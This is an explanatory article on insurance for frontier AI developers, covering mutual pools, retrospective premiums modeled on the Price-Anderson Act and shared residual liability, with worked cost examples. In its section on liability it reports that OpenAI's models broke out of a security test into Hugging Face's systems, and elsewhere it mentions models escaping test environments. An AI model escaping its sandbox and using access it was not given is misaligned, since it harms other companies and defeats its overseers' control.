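# Mutual Insurance Pools and Retrospective Premiums for AI Developers

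## Who pays when an AI developer causes more damage than it can pay for

In mutual insurance pools and retrospective premium schemes, the companies in an industry share the cost of damage that any one of them causes. In a mutual pool, the companies jointly own an insurer and pay into it. With retrospective premiums, each company receives a bill after the damage happens. Several writers on AI policy have proposed one or the other for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

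Their worry is about size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, takes seriously the warnings that an AI system could enable bioterrorism or escape its developer's control, and uses past disasters to give a sense of scale. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion, which no company could pay. (Trout works for a firm that sells AI insurance, though the research predates the job.)

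### What liability insurance does and where it stops

A liability insurer collects a premium and, in return, pays compensation that its customer owes to other people. The customer pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. Suppose a firm has a policy with a $10 million deductible and a limit of $300 million above it, and a court orders the firm to pay $1 billion. The firm pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $300 million, and the firm owes the remaining $690 million. If an exclusion applies to the loss, the firm owes the full $1 billion.

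Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which spreads a large loss over more capital. Insurance and reinsurance both depend on losses happening independently of each other. Warehouses in different towns seldom burn on the same night, so an insurer that covers thousands of them can predict a year's claims fairly well. The capital that insurers and reinsurers will commit to a kind of risk is called the market's capacity for that risk, and they commit little when one cause could produce all the claims at once.

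A firm with insurance also has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it through deductibles, inspections and lower premiums for safer customers, with mixed results. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied insurance against computer breaches and concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had enforced their security requirements inconsistently, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where firms already had too little reason to be careful.

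A firm cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Suppose a firm has $10 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The measure is worthwhile for the public because it cuts the expected damage from $1 billion a year to $500 million. But the firm can in practice lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss falls only from $100 million a year to $50 million. A firm that considered only money would skip the measure. If the accident then happened, the victims would go without $90 billion of the compensation they were owed unless taxpayers covered the shortfall.

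Insurance for the full $100 billion could fix this. An insurer that could check whether the firm had adopted the safety measure would charge at least $1 billion a year without it and about half that with it, so the firm would spend $200 million on the measure to save about $500 million in premiums. But the firm has no financial reason to buy the policy, because it would pay $1 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Cover on that scale would probably require a legal mandate and an insurer able to provide it.

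### The cover that developers have now

No insurer is known to offer cover on anything close to this scale. The public figures are few and second-hand. Dey (2025), relaying a *Financial Times* report for Reuters, wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the amount was significantly lower, but everyone it spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses in court. CSIS still used the $300 million figure in 2026. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright suit by book authors. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. A disaster that killed people or brought down a power grid could cost more.

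Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI policies, but with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry lacks enough capacity for the companies that supply models. CSIS quotes him explaining that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Thousands of unrelated businesses run the same few models, so a defect in one model could affect all its users at once. Insurance writers call these correlated losses, and an insurer can't spread them across its customers the way it spreads the risk of fire across scattered warehouses.

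Insurers also have trouble setting a price, partly because claims vary widely in size. CSIS notes that a chatbot's false statements cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written search summaries. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses or safeguards its models. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability and judged that it failed three outright, including those on maximum possible loss and the insurer's access to information.

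A developer can try to cover the losses it cannot buy insurance for. One way is self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money. OpenAI has considered doing this with funds from its investors, according to Dey. It has also discussed a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. CSIS reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s. A captive can buy reinsurance, and it keeps the reserved money from being spent on chips and salaries. But most of that money comes from the parent. If the firm in the example above moved $2 billion into a captive, the two together would still have only $10 billion to pay for $100 billion of damage. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" for this reason. Trout objects that a subsidiary lacks the independence to act as a check on the company that owns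 it.

### The exclusions of 2026

While AI developers were failing to find cover, insurers in the United States were obtaining permission to exclude AI risks from other companies' policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. A narrower version excludes only that last category. The third, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The general liability exclusion took effect on January 1, 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion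 for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to void the cover.

The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. PYMNTS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants. Insurers may never use the exclusions they get approved, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how many businesses have lost cover. AIG obtained approval but said publicly that it had no current plans to use the exclusions. In July, a vice president at ISO's parent company who had helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

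Most of these policies belong to companies that use AI, so the effect on developers is indirect. A business whose insurer refuses to pay for a model's error has more reason to seek compensation from the model's developer. Developers limit their liability to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers and would have signed no such contract.

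In the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings lean towards the worst case and are poor evidence of how likely it is. However, the broker Kalinich had made the same point about capacity a year earlier, from the insurance side of the market.

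### Two ways for developers to cover one another

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, who supply its capital and receive its surplus. Members pay premiums in advance, and the mutual can also demand further payments, known as calls, for example after a bad year. If five developers each paid $400 million a year into a mutual, the fund would hold $10 billion after five years without a claim, leaving aside running costs and investment returns. If one member then owed $16 billion in damages, the mutual would pay out its $10 billion and call on all five members for the other $6 billion, or $1.2 billion each. Shipowners have long insured one another this way through protection and indemnity clubs.

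A retrospective premium is charged to all participants after a loss, to help pay for it. The same five developers would pay nothing in years without a loss and build no fund. If one of them caused $16 billion of damage, all five would be billed, at $3.2 billion each under an equal split. American law places this kind of obligation on nuclear operators. Proposals for AI can differ on how to divide the bill and on whether the responsible developer must spend everything it has before the others pay.

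A mutual's call for extra money after a bad year looks much like a retrospective premium to the company that has to pay. The two differ more in what exists before the loss. A mutual already holds money and has a staff and board that can inspect members and charge the riskier ones more. A retrospective premium needs only a binding rule and someone to collect. It ties up no capital before a loss, but it depends on the other firms being able to pay when charged, perhaps just after a disaster has frightened their investors and customers.

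Both arrangements differ from an ordinary insurers' pool, in which several insurers share a risk too large for one. The customer of such a pool pays a premium and owes nothing more, and the insurers bear the loss. The word "mutual" can mislead here because it is also used for pools of insurers. CSIS, for example, describes Pool Re as a mutual reinsurance pool, and its members are insurers. The British government assembled it after IRA bombs in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the country's market for terrorism cover. A developer in either of the arrangements above would pay directly, and perhaps heavily, for a competitor's catastrophe, whereas the owner of one London office block does not get a bill when a bomb destroys another.

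### Whether developers are liable at all

A pool that covers liability pays out only if a court or a statute makes the developer liable; otherwise, the victims bear the loss. American law on this point is unsettled in late 2026. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had no contract covering this. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen defences, and CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed.

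The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who argue that existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the one that deployed it. The early suits concern harm to individuals. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes one in which a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies but left open whether a chatbot is a "product." The parties settled before any ruling on the merits. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court is jointly handling twelve cases in which the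 plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for psychological harm.

Proposals for state legislation conflict over when AI developers should be liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developers' pool would have a great deal to pay for under the model law and very little under the Illinois bill. Europe has no settled model either. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, though a revised directive on defective products now covers software.

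Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Congress, the business that deployed a model may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, though an insolvent developer may have little money to repay it.

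## The case for an insurer owned by the frontier developers

Cristian Trout has argued since 2024 that frontier developers should have to insure against catastrophes. By the end of 2025, Trout had concluded that a mutual would be the best insurer for this. Trout has since promoted the idea with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by Kvist and Dattani that sells AI insurance. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC's first investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

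AIUC's current market is businesses that want to use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). But *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes its work as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need. A developers' mutual would need those too, so AIUC could profit from the mutual its staff recommend. Two research organisations, not AIUC, funded the work behind Trout's main paper on the subject.

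### From nuclear law to a developers' mutual

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules for AI modeled on American nuclear law. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, so insurers would not need to hold capital against the same accident for several companies. The law would cap what the developer owed, at a level well above what it could pay, and require it to carry insurance. Trout estimates that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful and would mainly make them do less.

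Trout wanted the insurance to be compulsory partly because of the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. In AI, the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer's premium does not depend on the developer's optimism, and it turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill due this year. The mutual had only a small part in this first version. Insurers would probably have to pool their capital to cover such large risks, which would leave developers facing a monopoly, and Trout suggested a mutual as one way to prevent overcharging.

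Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a mutual as the first choice. Trout argues that insurance can outweigh moral hazard only if customers already have too little reason to be careful and the insurer has both the means and the motive to make them more careful.

Trout is not mainly worried that the largest developers would be unable to pay for losses. Alphabet and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while no company appears to have more than $20 billion of insurance, so both could pay for any loss that an insurer could. Trout expects insurance to make a real difference to solvency only at smaller developers.

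The bigger problem, on this account, is that developers have too little reason to be careful even when they could pay for the damage they cause. They are racing for a market in which the leader may take most of the profit. A developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. One bad accident would also damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, yet each company would rather leave the cost of prevention to the others. An insurer could help mostly through what it does before an accident, since its payout afterwards might cover little of the damage. A $2 billion policy, the minimum Trout has in mind, would cover 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

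### Why the customers should own the insurer

An investor-owned insurer earns money for its shareholders by collecting more from customers than it pays out, whereas a mutual returns any surplus to the customers who own it. Trout argues that mutual ownership removes much of the conflict between insurer and customer and substantially lowers premiums.

Ownership also affects who gains from safety research. Suppose an insurer pays for a better way to stop AI agents from leaving a test environment. Claims fall, and a competitor that spent nothing on the research can offer the same developers a lower price. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made this point about insurers in general, and Trout uses it to explain why competing insurers invest too little in prevention. In a mutual that covered every frontier developer, the members would split the cost of the research and receive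 the savings. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house.

Some of this advantage comes from having no competitors, so an investor-owned monopoly would also keep the savings from its research. Trout's own example, American Nuclear Insurers, is investor-owned and is the only provider of some compulsory nuclear cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

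The argument about concealment is more specific to mutuals. A developer that knows of a weakness in its model can save on premiums by keeping quiet, and an outside insurer may not know what to ask. Trout argues that this information gap is smaller in a mutual, so it can price risk more accurately and leave less room for fraud. The other members build similar systems and could recognise an implausible answer. But a developer has more reason to keep its methods from rivals than from an outside insurer.

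Trout also expects members to press one another to be careful, since all of them pay when one has an accident, and describes this peer pressure as a very efficient way to monitor and enforce. Nearly all the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them, which makes it hard for an ordinary insurer or a government agency to judge their safeguards. Trout suggests that developers occasionally lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes.

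The historical evidence for mutuals is encouraging but indirect, since none of it comes from frontier AI. Trout reports that scholars agree that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. However, the companies that formed mutuals may already have been unusually willing to cooperate, in which case the record overstates the effect of ownership itself.

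Trout points out a danger in insuring a whole industry through one insurer. Courts judge negligence largely by comparing a company with its industry. If every developer used the same weak safeguard, a victim would struggle to prove that any of them had been negligent. The insurer could then keep claims down by leaving the industry's standards low, and might even oppose a member that wanted to raise them. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay even when a developer had met the industry's standards, so it could reduce claims only by reducing accidents. This is why Trout has continued to favour strict liability. American law mostly does not impose it on AI developers, so a mutual formed under current law might regulate safety less effectively than Trout hopes.

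### Why it would not form unaided

Developers have little incentive to set up a mutual voluntarily. A company that paid for catastrophe cover while its rivals did not would have less to spend on competing with them. Trout counts this coordination problem among the main reasons the market for this insurance fails on the demand side. The largest developers could also insure themselves through pure captives, and any developer may expect the government to step in after a disaster.

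Commercial insurers would not fill the gap either. After talking with insurers, Trout concluded that a few large specialist firms might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while a cyber policy with the same limit would typically cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. At Trout's prices, an insurer could pay out the full limit every 10 to 17 years and break even, leaving aside its running costs. Trout expects that hardly anyone would sell cover much above $500 million.

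The insurers are unnamed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with the reported cover of up to $300 million that OpenAI obtained. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, a far more familiar product.

The insurance industry has enough capital to write a $2 billion policy. Trout puts the surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and airlines and nuclear operators already buy policies with limits in the low billions. Insurers are reluctant because frontier AI changes quickly and has produced almost no relevant court decisions or records of losses. When a new risk is modest, an insurer can sell small policies and learn from the claims, but it cannot do this when the first claim might ruin it.

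Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more hopeful about ordinary business risks. They think insurers could offer companies cover in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if the industry works together on data and standards. But they do not expect conventional insurers to provide most of the capacity for catastrophes caused by frontier models. For those, they suggest a mutual as part of a layered scheme with a government backstop. They classify the mutual as a group captive, an insurer that several companies own jointly. Trout regards this as more independent than a pure captive because no single member would control the board. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the broker Aon are among the report's authors, though those listed do not necessarily endorse every claim.

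### A mandate with a threat behind it

Trout would remedy the missing demand with a "narrow, deep and restrictive" legal requirement to buy insurance. Only the few frontier developers would have to comply, and only for catastrophes named in the law. These could include attacks with biological or chemical weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure, and large-scale failures among many interacting AI agents. Insurers usually exclude several of these from ordinary policies, so the mandate would forbid such exclusions.

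The limit would be about $2 billion or more for each developer, partly so that the insurer has good reason to study a developer's models before selling it a policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

Developers could not use pure captives to comply. Trout argues that if they could, the largest companies would insure themselves, leaving smaller competitors with no affordable cover. The insurer would also need a strong financial rating, such as an A or better from AM Best, an agency that grades insurers' ability to pay claims. This requirement is especially important for a mutual, because its owners pay the premiums and may be tempted to set them too low. Doing so would hurt the mutual's rating, and below an A it could no longer provide the compulsory cover.

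A mandate alone would not produce an insurer willing to sell $2 billion of cover, and Trout does not want AI development to stop for lack of one. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a worse alternative if they do not. That alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market will not take. The government would compel insurers to take part. Trout's precedent for the association is American Nuclear Insurers.

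Trout expects such a pool to charge substantially higher premiums than a mutual and to have more adversarial relations with developers. It would probably spend less on preventing losses than a mutual, though more than any other kind of insurer. Trout still calls it "an excellent second best" because, like a mutual, it would concentrate on these few risks and have no competitors. The threat of a mandate would be useful only if developers believed lawmakers would impose it on both the AI companies and the insurers. Otherwise, developers might prefer to wait and lobby against it.

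Trout contrasts this design with a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate, which would require many developers and the businesses using their models to insure against a wide range of harms, mostly small and frequent ones. The required limit might be about $100 million, and insurers could choose what to exclude. This mandate would be easier to introduce, because several specialist insurers would probably compete to sell the policies. But Trout predicts that they would exclude catastrophes, put little effort into studying each customer and learn the right price only as claims came in. Google and Microsoft would use their own captive insurers. If the law set no minimum financial rating, weak insurers might also undercut careful ones. The mandate would produce many new policies but little or no improvement in safety.

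The stricter mandate need not be expensive for the largest developers. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for Alphabet or Microsoft, which each take in hundreds of billions of dollars. The burden would be heavier for a start-up, and Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity.

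The 2025 paper describes the mutual as unlikely to form without a mandate. Writing for a wider audience in January 2026, Trout suggested that the government could first endorse the mutual and signal that it would not attack it, then impose a mandate and a compulsory pool only if that failed. This approach is politically easier, but it depends more on developers solving the coordination problem that, by Trout's account, stops them from buying adequate cover now.

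### What the mutual would do

Each member would pay a premium based on how risky it was and how much AI it developed and deployed. The mutual would require a developer to meet a safety and security standard before selling it a policy. Trout gives the example of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. Cyber insurers have similarly refused cover to companies without multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to an employee's phone as well as a password.

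After that, the mutual would keep checking. Trout recommends red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because such tests cost far less on a model than on a nuclear plant. Like other insurers, the mutual might refuse to pay for an accident caused by gross negligence. The law could also require it to search for dangers not yet included in any policy. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers priced risks reasonably well when they knew they were covering them, as with pandemics in life insurance, but badly when they had not considered them, as with terrorism before September 11, 2001.

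Setting the right premium for each member would be difficult. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell how risky a particular AI company is. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that crude prices can still help. Suppose two developers operate at the same scale, but one has much better safeguards. If the mutual can measure only scale, both pay the same premium, and the careful one gets no reward. But each would pay more if it deployed its models more widely, which would discourage both from expanding too fast. Incentives for better safeguards would then have to come from the conditions of cover and from other members.

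Trout also argues that prices can be useful even when data is scarce. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, while the latest government estimate was once in 20,000 years. Trout judges the insurers' estimate to have been within the right order of magnitude. But AI changes faster than reactors did. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a model of losses based on last year's claims may already be out of date.

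The latest version of the proposal emphasises accident investigation. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that the courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier risks. Most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert inquiry into what went wrong. The mutual would instead have members review one another's incidents, as well as enforce standards and pool safety research.

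The article appeared a week after OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Like a mutual, such a body could write safety rules, but in a mutual the developers would have their own money at stake when another member broke the rules.

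A frank incident review, such as one explaining why a model escaped its test environment, might help victims prove that the developer was negligent. Trout notes that after cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating such evidence. The company then learns less from the attack. To address this, Trout proposes strict liability and laws that force companies to disclose incidents.

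The mutual might also try to influence those laws. In 2024 Trout expected insurers of AI catastrophes to lobby for stricter safety regulation, as car insurers did for airbags. The 2025 paper addresses the opposite worry, that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. It cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. That finding is less reassuring for a mutual whose owners would be the AI developers that victims sue.

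## The case for charging every developer after one causes a catastrophe

Trout's mutual would sell each developer a policy of about $2 billion, but a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to an AIUC estimate cited in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Developers are unlikely to set aside that much in advance, since the money might sit idle for decades. With retrospective premiums, they would instead be billed after a catastrophe.

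American nuclear operators already have to help pay for one another's accidents under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Some proposals for AI follow the Act closely, while others would change who pays first and how much.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The operator's own insurer pays first. The operator of a reactor of at least 100 megawatts must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million in its rule *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. One policy covers all the reactors at a site. The commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. That is roughly 0.2% of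 the policy limit, whereas the insurers who spoke to Trout would want 6% to 10% for an AI catastrophe policy.

Damage above $500 million falls on the secondary layer, which the operators of all 95 participating reactors fund through retrospective premiums. If an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public, the insurer pays $500 million and the operators owe the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes ten times as much as a company with one. Every operator pays the same premium per reactor whatever its safety record, including the operator that had the accident.

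The law limits both the premium an operator can owe for one accident and the amount it must pay in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) set these limits at $158,026,000 and $24,714,000 per reactor, and it must adjust them for inflation at least once every five years. An operator charged the full premium could therefore spread it over more than six years, and the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the yearly limit protects reactor owners after a major accident but could slow payments to victims.

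The owners of the 95 reactors contribute at most about $15 billion, which brings the total to $15.5 billion with the operator's own insurance. If a court finds that the damage may exceed that total, a 5% surcharge can raise it to about $16.3 billion. That amount is also the limit on the industry's liability, so the operator responsible does not have to sell its other assets to pay victims. If the damage exceeds the limit, Congress must decide whether to compensate victims further. The law sets out a procedure for that decision but names no source of money.

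The limit applies separately to each reactor that has an accident. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site, the limit would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a separate set of premiums for each reactor.

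No operator has had to pay a retrospective premium for an accident, because no accident has done enough damage to use up the first layer. The costliest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. The Act therefore shows that a government can impose such a duty on an industry, but not how promptly operators would pay or how many would contest the bill.

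The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bring newly licensed reactors into the system until December 31, 2065, and reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the cost of their worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that the system assures victims of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might provide later or not at all.

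### Friedman's shared residual liability

Ben Gil Friedman, a University of Pennsylvania law student who held a research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a different design in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). When a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer in an American state becomes insolvent, the state's association charges the surviving insurers and uses the money to pay the failed company's claims.

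Charging every developer would help victims if the other developers could pay. It should also make the industry bear more of the risk it creates. Take the firm from the first section, which had $10 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Under Friedman's rule, the other developers would owe the $90 billion that it could not pay, an expected loss of $900 million a year. The safety measure that halved the chance of an accident cost $200 million a year and would save them $450 million a year.

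The measure would still save the firm itself only $50 million a year in expected losses. Any extra care would have to come from its peers, who would have reason to press the firm to adopt the measure or even to pay for it themselves. Friedman's case depends on them doing something like this.

Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and to share alignment tools, which detect and restrain dangerous behaviour by AI systems. A company earns little from tools that competitors can copy, but if it had to help pay for a competitor's catastrophe, it would gain from sharing them. Friedman suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law to make clear that rivals may cooperate in this way.

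Developers might also set up a mutual to insure themselves against the bills. Friedman imagines a tiered mutual in which developers that met minimum safety standards could buy basic cover and those that did more could buy further layers. The main obstacle to Trout's mutual is that developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover. Shared liability would give them a reason by exposing them to a large new risk whether or not they joined a mutual, so a legal requirement to insure might be unnecessary.

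Friedman also argues that shared liability would weaken the race between developers. Friedman illustrates the race by quoting Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been slow to develop humanoid robots because of the danger but sped up after deciding that others would build them anyway. If developers had to pay for one another's disasters, they would have a common interest in slowing the riskiest work. But the reward for getting ahead would be just as large, and a developer that expected to win most of the market might keep racing and accept the possible bill.

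One argument for shared liability is that governments regulate too slowly and know too little. For example, a rule that required audits only of models above a certain size could soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous. Shared liability would leave the choice of precautions to developers, who know the technology best and can act at once. It would also work alongside other rules and commercial insurance. If insurers began to sell catastrophe cover, the other developers would start paying at a higher level of damage.

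Friedman acknowledges that none of this works unless courts hold developers liable. For example, the Illinois bill that would protect developers who publish safety documents would leave the other developers with little to fear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would suit the scheme better because it would impose strict liability. It would also make some developers pay for others' shares of the damage, but only those whose own conduct helped cause it. Friedman would also charge companies that had no part in the disaster.

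### When the other developers would start to pay

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its competitors had to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which other developers would owe nothing until the responsible developer had spent everything it could. That developer would lose as much as it would today, so the scheme would give it no new reason to be careless.

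Friedman doubts that the responsible developer should always have to pay all it can before the others contribute. It might be close to an important advance in safety, and if it failed, its staff and technology could go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign adversary. The law could instead make the others start paying once the responsible developer had paid a fixed sum or a set percentage of what it could afford. It could also leave the decision to an official, or require the responsible developer to pay all it can first except in unusual cases.

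Suppose a developer causes $60 billion of damage and can pay $25 billion. With an exhaustion threshold, it pays the full $25 billion and its peers owe the remaining $35 billion. If its peers instead had to start paying once it had paid 60% of what it could, it would pay $15 billion and keep $10 billion, and its peers would owe $45 billion. With $10 billion less to lose, the developer would have less reason to be careful.

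A fixed sum of $20 billion would let this developer keep $5 billion. But if a smaller developer with $5 billion did the same damage, it would run out of money before its peers had to pay anything, leaving victims with $15 billion in uncompensated losses. A fixed sum would need an exception for such cases. Leaving the choice to an official avoids this gap, but the developers that the government considered most important would then have the most reason to expect a rescue.

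Friedman suggests treating the peers' payments as loans, which the developer that caused the catastrophe would repay over time. In the 60% example, it would survive with $10 billion and a debt of up to $45 billion. The debt would restore much of its reason to be careful, if it expected to earn enough to repay. But a company that had just caused a catastrophe might have few customers left, in which case the loan would do little more than delay its failure. The government could also deny such a company grants and safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that follow certain rules.

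Friedman's last reply is that moral hazard already exists. A developer that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause is taking risks at the expense of potential victims, most of whom have no influence over it. Shared liability would move that cost to its competitors, who would have more reason to intervene the more reckless it became. This reply is strong if the developer must spend everything it has before its competitors pay anything, because its own incentives are then no worse than before. It is weaker if competitors start paying earlier, since the early payments encourage risk. It also depends on competitors being able to detect recklessness and do something about it.

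### Dividing a $35 billion bill

With an exhaustion threshold, the peers in the $60 billion example owe $35 billion between them. Suppose there are four peers, A, B, C and D, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the group's revenue. The law could charge them equally or in proportion to revenue, and it could also adjust for how dangerous each one is. The charge by risk in the table uses invented ratings, which halve A's share because its safeguards are unusually good and triple D's because its safeguards are poor.

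| Peer | Share of revenue | Equal charge | Charge by size | Charge by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $8.75 billion | $14 billion | $7 billion |
| B | 30% | $8.75 billion | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| C | 20% | $8.75 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| D | 10% | $8.75 billion | $3.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

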